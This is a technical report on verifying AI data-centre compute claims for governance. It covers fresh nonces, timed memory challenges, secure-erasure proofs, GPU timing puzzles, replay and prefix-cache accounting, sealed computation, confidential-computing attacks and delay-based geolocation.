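Each noise matrix is the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one, so removing the noise takes little computation. With *n* = 8,192 and *r* = 64, creating and removing it increases the number of multiplications by about 5%. The prover has to hash the intermediate results because, if only the final product were hashed, a cheating prover could set *A* and *B* to all zeros and compute just the product of the two noise matrices, which is easy. Komargodski and colleagues conjecture that there is no such shortcut for the intermediate results, but they have not proved it.

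Hashing may be the harder problem in practice. This example produces about 8.6 billion intermediate numbers to hash, while an H100 can finish the multiplication in about a millisecond. Komargodski and colleagues show that the relative overhead shrinks as the matrices grow, but a data centre would need it to be small at the matrix sizes its models use.

*SEDULity* (2025) applies a similar idea to training and matrix multiplication, and points out that a prover who already knows the product still cannot produce the record without doing the work. This helps an inspector who wants to account for chip time, because a prover with a month-old answer would have to redo the work after the seed arrived. The prover still chooses the matrices, however, so the verifier would have to check separately that they came from the declared model.

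### Where the random value comes from

| Source | Earliest start it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text that the verifier adds to the prompt | When the verifier released the text | The prover can prepare anything that comes before it |
| Sampling seed chosen by the verifier | When the verifier released the seed | It does not date the prompt's processing or predictable answers |
| Public beacon | When the beacon published the latest value | Long gaps between values, and possible leaks |
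| Customer's own request | When the request arrived | The prover may have written it |

A public beacon such as Bitcoin makes later disputes easier to settle, because outsiders can look up its values without relying on the verifier's notes. Sengupta and Ruj explain that Bitcoin miners cannot solve a puzzle in advance because the puzzle includes the hash of the latest block, and that a new block appears roughly every ten minutes. Each block's hash is hard to predict, but ten minutes is 75 times as long as the job in the running example. If the latest block dates from 13:52, the prover could have used it to compute an answer at 13:53. Hashing the block together with a request number would give every request a different nonce, but the prover could compute all those nonces as soon as the block appeared.

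A verifier can send its own nonces much more often, even one for every request. A rival state might object to feeding text chosen by an inspector into its models, since carefully written text can change how a model behaves. To address this, the two sides could choose the nonce together. The prover commits to a random number, the verifier sends another, the prover reveals its own, and a hash of the two becomes the nonce. Neither side can then steer the result, provided that a refusal to reveal counts as a failed check. The prover can compute the nonce as soon as it receives the verifier's number, so that is the earliest the workload could have started.

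The nonce also has to be compulsory, because a prover would otherwise omit the nonce whenever it wanted to use a prepared answer. *AEX* (2026), a design for signed records of requests to AI services, recommends nonces from the client but leaves them optional so that existing software keeps working.

Customers' requests can serve as challenges without any change to the service. Their unpredictable wording acts as a nonce, so the work must have happened after the request arrived and before the answer was sent. The method fails if the prover wrote the request or saw it earlier, and it is weak for routine requests that many customers send in the same words.

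A prover can write some requests itself, prepare the answers in advance, and treat all other requests honestly. The verifier would not detect this by posing as a customer and sending its own requests, because the prover knows which requests it wrote. A nonce in every request would also cover the ones the prover wrote. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed only hashes and forwards traffic, so adding nonces would require an additional inward channel, which the prover would want to inspect.

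### The eight seconds with a fresh challenge

The record of the answer sent at 14:00:08 could combine the methods above as follows. This is a sketch, and no one has tested the combined protocol as a whole.

1. At 14:00:00 the request reaches the gateway, which hashes it. The verifier releases an eight-token nonce, and both sides record the time.
2. The prover's software puts the nonce at the front of the prompt and hashes it with the request number to obtain the sampling seed.
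3. The model generates 270 tokens. The software stores them with a fingerprint of the activations or of keys from a later layer.
4. At 14:00:08 the answer leaves through the gateway, and the prover's commitment to the whole record reaches the verifier.
5. If the verifier later selects this record, the secure facility reruns the model with the same nonce and seed, and compares the results.

An answer computed at 10:00 would fail because its fingerprint would not depend on the nonce. If the prover ran the old text through the model again after 14:00:00, the fingerprint would be right, but many of the tokens would not match the seed unless the answer was highly predictable. The prover could no longer use a month-old log to account for the seventeen and a half hours of its training run, because each answer would require new computation during those hours.

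A passing record shows that someone ran the declared model on this prompt after 14:00:00 and finished by 14:00:08, within the error of the clocks and buffers. It does not show that the work took all eight seconds or which building it was done in. The prompt and answer total about seven kilobytes, so a network can carry them elsewhere and back in a small fraction of those eight seconds.

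## Response deadlines for memory and processors

Relaying an answer over a network costs only milliseconds, so a verifier who allows eight seconds cannot tie the answer to particular chips. A far shorter deadline can, if the verifier asks for something that the right machine can supply sooner than anyone could recompute it or fetch it from elsewhere. The deadline *D* has to satisfy

time for an honest reply < *D* < the shorter of (time to recompute, time to fetch)

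with room on both sides for measurement error. The speed of light limits fetching. Light covers about 200 metres of glass fibre in a microsecond, so a reply that arrives within a microsecond of the question cannot have come from more than 100 metres away.

Tight deadlines work best for challenges that test memory. Reading a number from a computer's main memory takes only about 100 nanoseconds, so even a short trip over a network adds a noticeable delay. Generating a long answer takes seconds on any machine, so a few milliseconds of network delay hardly change the total.

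### Which memory replied

Cankaya uses the term memory challenge for a timed question about what a machine's memory holds. The verifier picks a random location in data the prover has declared, such as the model's weights or a KV cache, and a probe near the machine times the reply. The verifier doesn't have to see the contents, because a network tap could hash the replies like any other traffic, and the secure facility could later compare them with the committed weights or with a rerun.

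A prover can't recompute a model's weights quickly, so the deadline for weights only has to rule out fetching them from elsewhere. But a prover can quickly rebuild a KV cache. For the 270-token answer from a 70-billion-parameter model, this takes about 3.8 × 10¹³ operations, or 38 milliseconds on an H100 that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. A deadline of a few microseconds rules out rebuilding the cache, but a deadline of one second does not. The verifier should ask about later layers, because a prover could discard the first layer's keys and quickly rebuild any one of them on request.

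How well a deadline rules out fetching depends on the precision of the probe. Cankaya groups memory into response-time domains, meaning sets of places whose delays the verifier cannot tell apart. The typical figures are:

| Where the data is | Time to read it |
|---|---|
| Main memory of the same server | 70 to 200 nanoseconds |
| Main memory of another server, over a fast direct link | 1 to 2 microseconds |
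| A very fast solid-state drive | About 3 microseconds |

On a well-tuned connection, the timing noise is tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds, so a probe beside the server should be able to tell that server's memory from a neighbouring server's. If the probe sat behind the gateway, which holds packets for 10 milliseconds or more, it could not tell the three places apart, and they would belong to one domain.

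Cankaya treats memory challenges as an optional addition to the taps. Depending on the precision required, they could need anything from a slight modification of the taps to a separate probe for every server. Nobody has yet shown that a timing probe on the network can distinguish one server's main memory from another's. Earlier systems took measurements closer to the hardware being tested. SAGE, for example, timed a GPU from a protected program on the GPU's host computer, and TrustCheckpoints used a trusted microcontroller wired to the device.

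In the running example, suppose the prompt began with the nonce released at 14:00:00, and a probe at 14:00:03 asks for keys from a later layer. A correct reply would show that someone computed those keys within the three seconds and that the keys were in the right domain at the end of that time. Hardware in another building could still have computed the cache and sent it over. At 327,680 bytes per token, the cache for 270 tokens is 88 megabytes, which a 400-gigabit link carries in under two milliseconds. But hiding an 88-megabyte transfer from the taps is much harder than hiding one of seven kilobytes.

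### Filling the memory until nothing else fits

A prover might also use the memory for something else and copy the declared data into place shortly before a challenge. A verifier that knows the machine's capacity can prevent this by having the prover fill all of the memory with random-looking, incompressible data and then challenging random locations. A prover that passes can have kept almost nothing else in memory.

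This procedure is a memory wipe, and the protocol behind it is called a proof of secure erasure. Anything the machine holds afterwards must have arrived or been computed since the wipe, except for data in any small part of memory that the wipe could not reach. An answer prepared at 10:00 would not survive a wipe at noon unless the prover had a copy elsewhere.

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) traces these protocols to one published by Perito and Tsudik in 2010, in which the verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its memory. Until 2019, all such software-based protocols assumed that the device was isolated, since a helper could otherwise store the data and respond on the device's behalf. Enforcing isolation may require jamming radio signals or putting the device in a metal cage.

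Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, replace the requirement that the device be isolated with a deadline for its replies. They assume a helper with unlimited memory and computing power, who can rearrange the device's memory before every question but is too far away to help between a question and its reply. The standard for contactless payment cards also times short exchanges, to stop a thief from relaying a card's signal. A 2019 erasure protocol had already used timing, but Bursuc and colleagues found a flaw that let the device delete data after each question if no later question could reach it.

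Sending the random data takes a long time for large machines. According to samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, a July 2026 post from Amodo Design, a 400-gigabit link would need two to three hours to fill the 500 terabytes in one rack. Amodo therefore uses a protocol by Bursuc and colleagues in which the prover generates the data itself:

1. The verifier sends a short random seed, which determines the hash function H for this session.
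2. Both sides use the same graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way arrows that never form a loop. The prover computes a label for each node *n* from the labels of its parents *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, the nodes with arrows into it:

   *L*(*n*) = H(*n* ‖ *L*(*p*₁) ‖ … ‖ *L*(*p*ₖ))

3. The prover fills its memory with the labels of an agreed set of *m* nodes.
4. The verifier asks for the label at one random location and times the reply. It repeats this for *r* rounds.
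5. The verifier compares the replies with labels it has computed itself, and rejects the proof if any reply is wrong or late.

Bursuc and colleagues require the graph to be depth-robust. Suppose a cheating prover keeps the labels of any *k* nodes, where *k* is less than *m*. At least *m* − *k* of the agreed nodes must then lie at the end of a path of γ or more nodes whose labels are all missing. The prover has to compute the labels along a path in order, so extra processors do not speed up the computation. A simple chain of labels would not work as the graph, because the prover could store every tenth label and rebuild any missing one with at most nine hashes.

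If *q* is the number of hashes the prover can compute before the deadline, the protocol is secure when

*q* < γ

A prover with room for only *M*′ labels then passes all *r* rounds with probability at most (*M*′/*m*)ʳ, plus a negligible term. In an example from Bursuc and colleagues, malicious software tries to hold back 6 of a device's 100 kilobytes of memory. It passes one round 94% of the time, but 112 rounds in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. The verifier needs 688 rounds for the same assurance against a prover that holds back 1% of its memory. That number doesn't depend on the size of the memory, but on an H100 with 80 gigabytes, 1% is 800 megabytes.

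Labelling the graph must also take very little working space, because the software cannot erase the memory it is using for the calculation. Bursuc and colleagues designed their graph so that each label can overwrite data the prover no longer needs. The proof for one earlier protocol covered only 1/32 of the device's memory.

### How many hashes fit into a millisecond

Amodo tested the protocol on a server with a 32-core AMD processor and Nvidia H200 chips. The processor computed 40.9 million hashes a second. The engineers assumed a round trip of one millisecond, which gives

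*q* = 40,900,000 × 0.001 = 40,900

In this construction γ is always a power of two, so the smallest value that satisfies the condition is 2¹⁶ = 65,536. For the GPU, which uses a different hash function, γ is set to 32,768. Using two functions stops the GPU from helping to recompute the labels in main memory, because it is slow at the processor's function. It likewise stops the processor from helping to recompute the labels in GPU memory.

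Choosing γ no larger than necessary saves a lot of time, because the prover computes most labels in a graph only to reach the ones it stores. A single graph for 130 gibibytes of memory would store about 4.4 billion labels of 32 bytes, but the prover would have to compute 9.1 trillion, about 2,000 times as many. That would take more than 61 hours at the measured rate. With γ = 65,536, the prover can divide the memory into many small graphs, each storing 65,536 labels, or two mebibytes. Smaller graphs need fewer intermediate labels for each stored one, and the prover can compute many graphs at once. These figures come from a corrected analysis. Amodo's original post overlooked the need to store only labels that are hard to recompute.

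| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hash rate of the server processor | 40.9 million a second | Measured |
| Round trip | 1 millisecond | Assumed |
| Wiping the volatile memory of a GB200 tray | 43 minutes | Scaled up from tests on the H200 server |
| Filling one 1-terabyte drive | About 1 hour 35 minutes | Measured |
| Wiping a GB200 tray with 15 terabytes of drives | Over 24 hours | Scaled up from that drive |

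A GB200 tray is one shelf of a rack of recent Nvidia AI chips. Its volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, includes the main memory and the fast memory attached to the chips. The drives take much longer to wipe than this memory because they cannot sustain their advertised write speed. The drive that Amodo tested was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 gibibytes and averaged 160 mebibytes a second. Writing to several drives in parallel might shorten the wipe, and Amodo plans to test this.

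The values of *q* and γ leave a fairly small margin. A prover with hardware that computes this hash 1.6 times as fast as the AMD processor could do 65,536 hashes in a millisecond, and the security proof would no longer apply. Doubling γ would double the margin and, by samdorey's formula for the number of intermediate labels, add about 13% to the hashing. A deadline of 100 microseconds would reduce *q* to 4,090, one sixteenth of γ, but honest machines would have to respond reliably in that time.

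One millisecond is a cautious assumption for recomputation because a fast network would give a cheating prover less time. It would be too loose as an actual deadline for replies, since it would put every server in the building, and any machine within 100 kilometres of fibre, into one response-time domain. A tray could then pass with its share of the labels stored on a neighbouring tray. samdorey notes that data could also move from tray to tray if the prover wiped them in turn, so all the trays need wiping at the same time. Cankaya mentions physically disconnecting the machine as an alternative to timing.

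Operating systems make it hard for a program to reach all of a machine's memory, because they give programs virtual addresses instead of physical ones and may move data between memory and disk. Amodo's erasure program therefore runs inside the kernel of a stripped-down Linux. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, it wiped more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of an attached drive. Amodo expects to reduce the memory it cannot wipe in a large system to less than one gibibyte. A gibibyte can still hold the weights of a model with 500 million parameters, or the last-layer activations of about 240 answers like the one in the running example. Amodo has not yet measured the challenge phase or found a way to wipe the network switches, which have their own memory.

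### Proofs of space without an ideal hash function

The security proof for this erasure protocol treats H as a random oracle, an idealized function that gives every new input a completely random output. No real function does this. For speed, Amodo's processor uses a function built from AES, a standard cipher. samdorey judges it close enough to a random oracle, but a speed test cannot show whether it is.

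Work on proofs of space, a related protocol, shows that timed storage checks do not in principle need this idealisation. The prover shows that it has set aside a given amount of storage and is still using it for the agreed data. It may have other storage that the verifier does not know about, so the proof alone cannot show that a machine has no free storage left.

Ball and Guan (2026), in *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space*, say that to their knowledge all earlier proofs of space relied on a random oracle or on assumptions tailored to the purpose. In their protocol, the stored data *y* must have a short description, because the verifier sends only a small seed *x*, but the prover must not be able to store a short description in place of *y*. Both requirements can hold because the prover has a long time *T* to fill its storage and only a short time *t* to reply.

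Let *K*ᵗ(*y*) be the length of the shortest program that produces *y* within *t* steps. For data of *N* bits, Ball and Guan need a function *f*, with *y* = *f*(*x*), such that

*K*ᵀ(*y*) is small, but *K*ᵗ(*y*) is close to *N*

The prover has enough time in the filling phase to expand the seed into the full data, but the reply phase is too short for it to rebuild the data from a much shorter description, even if it also has the seed. If the verifier allowed as much time for the reply as for filling, the prover could store only the seed and rebuild the data when asked.

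The prover stores *y* = *f*(*x*), together with the root of a hash tree over *y* and a short proof that the root is correct. Later the verifier picks random positions in *y*, and the prover has to open them before the deadline. Because the proof shows that the root matches *f*(*x*), the verifier does not have to compute *y* itself.

Ball and Guan prove two results, both assuming that some long computations stay hard even for circuits that can make lucky guesses. The first also assumes one-way functions and a suitable system of short proofs, and shows that a cheating prover must store nearly all *N* bits. The second replaces these with a collision-resistant hash function, but guarantees only that the prover stores about *N* raised to the power 1/*c* bits, for some constant *c*. If *c* were 2, a prover that should be storing a trillion bits might store only a million. Ball and Guan report no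 speeds because they wanted to show that such protocols can exist, not to build a practical one.

### Work that waits for memory

Proofs of secure erasure, like VDFs, depend on an estimate of how fast the prover's best machine is. These estimates are risky because a specialised chip can do arithmetic far faster than an ordinary processor. *PoSME* (Condrey, 2026) describes a chain of work whose speed depends mainly on memory latency, which differs less between machines than arithmetic speed does.

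The prover fills a one-gibibyte table with 2²⁴ blocks derived from a seed. In each step it reads eight blocks one after another, and the contents of each determine where to find the next. It then overwrites one block and hashes the result into a running record. Without the overwriting, the prover could discard blocks and rebuild them from the seed with little computation. The recommended length is about 67 million steps, which takes about two to three minutes. The verifier then checks a random sample of steps.

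Across 17 processor platforms, hashing took less than 3.5% of the time, and waiting for memory accounted for nearly all the rest. GPUs were 14 to 19 times slower than the processors beside them at running a single chain. An H100 could run up to 80 chains at once, one for each gibibyte of its memory, but no chain would finish sooner. Condrey estimates that a custom chip with the fastest memory would be about 1.3 times as fast as an ordinary processor.

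Condrey also gives a lower bound for provers that try to save memory. The product of storage *S* and computation *T* grows at least in proportion to the square of the number of steps *K*, written *S* · *T* = Ω(*K*²). At the recommended settings, a prover that stores only half the table must do about 170 times as much computation. Condrey only sketches the proof, which again assumes a random oracle.

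For dating a workload, differences between ordinary machines matter more than custom chips. The time for one step ranged from 1,783 nanoseconds on an Apple computer to 4,047 on a cloud server. To be sure of a minimum duration, a verifier has to assume the prover used the faster machine, although an honest prover with the slower one would need 2.3 times as long. Condrey states that the method proves how many steps were run, not how much time passed, and suggests feeding values from a public beacon into the chain to tie it to real dates. Like a VDF, the chain leaves the GPUs free for other work.

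### Timed puzzles for GPUs

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) try to measure how busy the GPU itself is without trusting the GPU or its host computer to report it. The verifier sends puzzles containing fresh random values, checks the answers and records how long they took. The researchers tested four kinds of puzzle on an Nvidia T4, a small older chip, and on an H100.

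The first is a hash search. The GPU tries one input *x* after another until it finds one with

H(*x*) < target

A lower target makes the search longer on average. The hash function, Argon2id, needs a megabyte of memory per thread, so the search occupies the GPU's memory as well as its processors. Solving times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the verifier needs many samples. Even an average over 300 puzzles is uncertain by about 6%. The verifier accepts if the average time is at most 1/λ, where λ is the lowest acceptable rate of solutions.

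In the VDF test, the T4 ran 256 chains of repeated squaring in parallel. Each chain has a fixed length, so the run times varied much less than those of the hash search. The times grew almost in proportion to the number of steps. This test mostly occupies the GPU's general-purpose cores.

Language models do most of their arithmetic on the chip's tensor cores, which specialise in multiplying matrices. Monfared and colleagues built a puzzle for these cores that uses matrices of 32,768 × 32,768 numbers, and ran it on the H100. One such multiplication takes about 7 × 10¹³ operations, but the verifier can check the result with far fewer. To test whether *AB* = *C*, it picks a random vector *v* and compares *A*(*Bv*) with *Cv*. Each comparison has at least an even chance of exposing a wrong result, so the five comparisons used in the experiments miss a wrong result at most about 3% of the time.

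The memory-residency test resembles a memory challenge but has a much looser deadline. The verifier has the prover store a 60-gigabyte block of random data in the H100's memory. At random intervals of up to two minutes, the verifier sends a nonce, and the GPU must compute a hash that draws on unpredictable parts of the block. If the block has moved to the host computer's memory, the data must cross a slower connection. In 550 measurements, response times in the two cases differed by more than 350 milliseconds and were easy to tell apart.

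Monfared and colleagues then ran language models on the same GPU as the puzzles.

| Test | GPU | Effect of a language model on the same GPU | Burden on honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash search | T4 | A 7-billion-parameter model caused longer delays than one with 1.1 billion | Continuous power use and fewer tokens a second |
| VDF | T4 | Delays varied with the model's use of the general-purpose cores | Continuous power use and fewer tokens a second |
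| Matrix multiplication | H100 | Larger models caused longer delays | Continuous power use and fewer tokens a second |
| Memory residency | H100 | A 72-billion-parameter model pushed part of the block out of the GPU's memory, and replies were visibly late | 60 gigabytes of memory, but little power or speed |

The residency test takes up three quarters of an H100's memory, leaving 20 gigabytes for the model. Over ten minutes of continuous use, it hardly slowed the models that still fit. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per weight has 140 gigabytes of weights. Two H100s can normally hold them, but with the test running the prover would need seven, and more to leave room for the KV cache. Challenging the weights themselves, as Cankaya proposes, would avoid this extra memory use because the prover stores them anyway.

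Monfared and colleagues say their measurements indicate use but do not cryptographically prove correct execution. They have not set thresholds for different types of GPU or measured how often the tests would flag an honest prover or miss a cheating one. In their experiments, they also made no attempt to hide the ordinary models they ran alongside the puzzles.

### A puzzle running beside real work

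A correct answer shows that someone computed the puzzle after the verifier released its random value. It does not show when any particular request to the language model beside it ran, because the model does not depend on that value and their only connection is that they compete for the same chip.

A delay shows at most that something else was using the chip. Suppose a puzzle that averages 100 milliseconds on an idle GPU now takes 125. If the puzzle and another job share the chip in simple proportion, the other job is using about 20% of it. That job could equally be a declared request or a step of a forbidden training run, since both consist mostly of matrix multiplications. The prover may also have run nothing else and waited 25 milliseconds before replying.

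A fast reply is stronger evidence than a slow one, because a prover can always delay an answer but cannot compute one faster than its hardware allows. If the inspected GPU solved the puzzle at full speed, it had little capacity for anything else during that time. An inspector could therefore use the puzzle to check a claim that chips were idle. The puzzle is less helpful for checking a claim that chips were serving customers, because busy chips should reply slowly and the prover can delay a reply for as long as it likes.

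A prover can also pause hidden work when a puzzle arrives and resume it afterwards. Pausing a training run for one second in every minute loses less than 2% of its time. Continuous puzzles would prevent this, but they would take capacity from honest customers. Pausing is less useful against the residency test, because the prover would have to bring the missing data back into the GPU's memory, which could take about a second for the full 60 gigabytes. If the hidden job fits into the remaining 20 gigabytes, the prover would not have to move any data.

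A deadline of hundreds of milliseconds also leaves time for another GPU to reply. Monfared and colleagues propose using small rounding differences to identify the model of GPU that produced an answer. This could reveal that a different type of chip replied, but they accept that an identical GPU elsewhere would pass.

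## Replayed, double-counted and outsourced work

A prover's claim about an answer can be false even if the answer is correct, depends on a fresh nonce and arrives on time. The prover may be reusing an old record, using one computation to support two claims, or submitting work that another machine did.

### Old records presented again

A replay works whenever the verifier would accept the same bytes twice. An old answer fails if the verifier creates a new nonce for every request and never reuses it. But many requests may share one random value, such as the output of a public beacon, and then an answer that passed at one data centre might pass again at another before the beacon publishes its next value.

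In the fresh-challenge protocol by Yesmukhanov and Tlessova, the input to the delay function therefore contains more than the random value *r*, the message *m* and the number of steps *T*:

*x* = H(*tag* ‖ *sid* ‖ *r* ‖ H(*m*) ‖ *T* ‖ *ctx*)

The session identifier *sid* is a number unique to one exchange. The tag names the protocol and its version, and *ctx* fixes the parameters and the application. Using such labels, which cryptographers call domain separation, prevents a value computed for one purpose from passing as evidence for another. For example, a reply to a memory challenge can't be reused as a record of inference. The software must also mark the length of each field, because joining "12" and "3" gives the same string as joining "1" and "23".

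An inspector could adapt this formula to inference by deriving the sampling seed from similar fields:

*seed* = H(*tag* ‖ *site* ‖ *sid* ‖ *r* ‖ *C*ₖ₋₁ ‖ H(*request*))

Here *C*ₖ₋₁ is the latest value of the log's hash chain that the verifier has received. If the prover moved an hour of Monday's log into Friday's, the answers would depend on Monday's chain values and fail the check. The chain value cannot replace the nonce, because the prover writes the log and could prepare a day of records and their chain values in advance. A busy server handles many requests at once, so the seed should use the last batch that closed before the request arrived. Otherwise each request would have to wait for the previous one.

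These extra fields add only a few dozen bytes of hashing per request. The larger burden is on the verifier, which must store a record of every session it has opened, including the nonce, the deadline, and whether an answer has arrived. At 1,000 requests a second, a list of used 16-byte identifiers would grow by about 500 gigabytes a year. Numbering the sessions in order avoids this growth, because the verifier then stores only the numbers still open and can reject every other number up to the latest one it has issued.

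The verifier also has to protect these records. If it restored its database on Friday from Monday's backup, it would lose its records of the sessions closed in between and might accept their answers again. Copying each closure to an outside witness log prevents this.

### When 900 of 1,000 tokens come from the cache

An inspector measuring how much work the chips did has to count each computation only once. Prefix caching makes this difficult even when the server is honest, because the server reuses stored keys and values for text that many prompts share. This reuse is legitimate, but an inspector who estimates the work from a log of only prompts and answers will overestimate it.

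Suppose a customer's prompt has 1,000 tokens. The first 900 are the operator's standard instructions, and the server has already stored their attention keys and values. The server processes only the last 100 tokens, then generates a 270-token answer. A 70-billion-parameter model performs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, ignoring the small amount of extra computation needed to compare new tokens with earlier ones.

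| | Operations if the server processes everything | Operations with 900 tokens from the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt of 1,000 tokens | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹³ |
| Answer of 270 tokens | 3.8 × 10¹³ | 3.8 × 10¹³ |
| Total | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 5.2 × 10¹³ |

The prover must therefore claim 71% fewer operations for this request. If it claimed the full amount, it could use about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations for something else. Eight billion such requests would free the 10²⁴ operations needed for a forbidden training run, and a service receiving 1,000 requests a second would reach that total in about three months.

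Rerunning the request would not expose the false claim, because cached keys are the same as newly computed ones. The log therefore has to include the reuse. A record could list the prompt's length as 1,000 tokens, the number taken from the cache as 900, and the earlier record that contains the original computation. The secure facility could then open the earlier record and check that it used the same weights and began with the same 900 tokens. Those tokens would count only in the earlier record, and their keys would keep that record's date. Only the new request's other 100 prompt tokens and its answer could support a claim about work done after 14:00:00.

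A dishonest prover would leave out the declaration. Timing could reveal the omission, but only if the prover didn't delay its answer. Processing all 1,000 tokens takes about 0.14 seconds on an H100 at 10¹⁵ operations a second, so if one such chip produced the first token of the answer after 0.05 seconds, it must have used the cache.

A stricter rule would count each shared beginning only once per period, regardless of what the prover declared. The facility would find repeated beginnings by comparing hashes of the prompts' first 100 tokens, first 200 and so on. This would be unfair to some honest provers, because the cache for 900 tokens takes up about 295 megabytes, and a server short of memory may delete it and later recompute it without getting credit for the second computation. Putting a fresh nonce in front of the instructions would remove the ambiguity by forcing the server to process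 them again for every request, which would take about an eighth of a second of H100 time each.

A prover might also enter one answer in two logs, such as those of two data centres under different inspectors. If the seed depends on the site and session, as in the formula above, the two entries need different seeds, so the prover usually has to generate two answers.

### Why an answer cannot identify its machine

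Suppose the prover sends the request to another building, which does all the work after 14:00:00 and returns the answer in time. Yesmukhanov and Tlessova prove a lemma, which they call identity blindness, that explains why the answer alone cannot reveal this. If two machines' accepted answers follow the same probability distribution, any test that uses only an accepted answer is equally likely to give any particular result for either machine, so the verifier can only guess which machine produced the answer.

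In the extreme case, two H100s that run the same software in the same way give answers that match bit for bit, so a verifier can't tell them apart even by rounding differences.

The lemma applies to answers that contain nothing tied to a particular producer. Evidence of the producer's identity has to come from outside the computation, for example from a registered key, a trusted observer or a physical measurement. Each modern AI chip contains its own secret key, which it can use to sign the verifier's nonce together with the hash of an answer. The signature shows that something holding the key handled the answer, but the chip could have signed an answer from the other building while it was busy training.

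Device attestation narrows this gap. The chip or its host computer signs the nonce together with a hash of the software it has loaded. If inspectors have read that software and know that it signs only answers it has computed itself, the signature is evidence of where the work took place. This evidence also depends on the software having no exploitable flaw and on nobody having copied the signing key.

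A dishonest machine can also relay attestation evidence by forwarding the verifier's challenge to a genuine machine and returning that machine's signed reply. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes a defence in which two protected programs on the same machine derive the same secret key from its hardware. One encrypts the verifier's nonce and the other must decrypt it, which fails if the programs are on different machines. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports on research that tested seven other ways of tying attestation to an encrypted connection. None of them stopped an attacker from showing the client a genuine server and diverting the client's data to a compromised one.

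### Sealing the machine around the work

Sealed computation is a protocol that tries to exclude outside help by cutting the machine off while it works. It divides the machine's software into the workload, which runs the model and which the verifier doesn't trust, and a small guard program with public source code. The guard controls the workload's connections to the outside world. A request then goes through five steps:

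1. The verifier encrypts the request and a nonce so that reading them takes two keys. The workload has one of the keys, and the guard has the other.
2. The workload receives the encrypted request and asks the guard to seal it. The guard cuts the workload's connections.
3. The guard releases the missing key and signs a statement of the time, the place and the software on the machine. The workload can now read the request and start computing.
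4. The workload gives the guard a hash of its finished output. The guard signs the hash and the time, and then restores the connections.
5. The workload sends the answer with both signed statements. The verifier checks the signatures, the nonce and the hash.

The encryption prevents the work from being outsourced before the seal closes, because nobody outside can read the request. The seal blocks outside results during the computation, and results that arrive after the connections return are useless because the output hash is already fixed. Blocking incoming data is enough to prevent outsourcing. Blocking outgoing data as well would protect the contents of the request.

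The signed times show when the sealed session ran, not when the computation inside it ran. The workload could sleep for a minute before it starts, or return a stored sentence without using the GPU. Likewise, the guard can confirm only that the workload used no more than the hardware inside the seal. The nonce still has to affect the prompt and the sampling seed, because the workload may have held a prepared answer when the seal closed.

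Sealing also slows a busy service, because servers normally add new requests to a batch while others are still running, and a sealed workload cannot accept new ones. The operator could seal a whole batch at once, but then the times would apply only to the batch as a whole, and short answers would wait for the longest one.

### Trusted hardware in its owner's hands

If the machine's owner can alter the guard or copy its signing key, both signed statements are worthless. The guard therefore needs a TEE that covers the GPU as well as the processor, which the industry calls confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that on recent chips, the GPU starts in a protected state and encrypts its links to the processor and to other GPUs. The verifier checks a signed statement from the processor, produced by Intel's TDX technology,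 and a separate report from the GPU.

The encrypted link slows inference by less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and hardly at all for one with 70 billion, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

The protection has gaps. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that the GPU controls access to its memory but stores the weights there unencrypted. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that attestation in multi-GPU Blackwell systems does not yet cover the software that manages the switches between the GPUs, or the switches' routing tables. Protection for a model spread over eight GPUs would depend on that routing.

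Physical attacks are a more serious problem. In 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reports that it can extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems, which attackers can use to defeat Nvidia's confidential computing and run AI workloads with no protection. Intel (2025) responded that its technology is still not meant to prevent such attacks.

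A later attack, DDRop, replays old encrypted data from memory. The processor accepts the data as current because these systems do not check whether it is fresh. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the equipment costs less than $200, and on Intel TDX the attack let researchers control protected virtual machines and forge attestations. A simple software patch cannot fix it. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes to attacks of this kind.

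Sakurai's alternative is to show that a machine is in a place where nobody can carry out a physical attack. An organisation signs a certificate for the unique ID of every processor it guards, and the verifier compares that ID with the one in the attestation. The check adds about five milliseconds. A forged attestation still carries the ID of the processor whose key the attacker stole, so the verifier would notice if the organisation had not certified that processor.

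*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) pursues the same aim by linking the attestation to a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security chip whose certificate comes from the cloud provider. Sakurai cites delays of 300 to 550 milliseconds for reading such a module.

Both designs assume that the data centre's owner is honest. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would lose more in reputation than it could gain from attacking its own machines. That argument is reasonable when a bank rents servers from a large cloud company, but here the owner is the prover. An inspector would have to hold the certificate key itself, record the processor IDs during visits, and rely on guards, cameras or tamper-evident seals between visits. This guarding would be far more expensive than five milliseconds of computing, and the evidence would be only as reliable as the guarding.

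### Limits from signal delay

The speed-of-light limit behind memory challenges also works over long distances. If a reply returns after a round trip of ρ seconds, the device lies within a distance of

*r* = ½ · ρ · κ · *c*

where *c* is the speed of light and κ is about two thirds for glass fibre. Several servers at known positions, called landmarks, each give a circle, and the device must lie where the circles overlap.

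Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried this on a rented Nvidia B200, using 169 public measurement points around the world. One point reported a physically impossible delay, and they discarded it. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all eleven false locations tested. The nearest point measured a delay of 0.79 milliseconds, which allows a distance of up to 79 kilometres.

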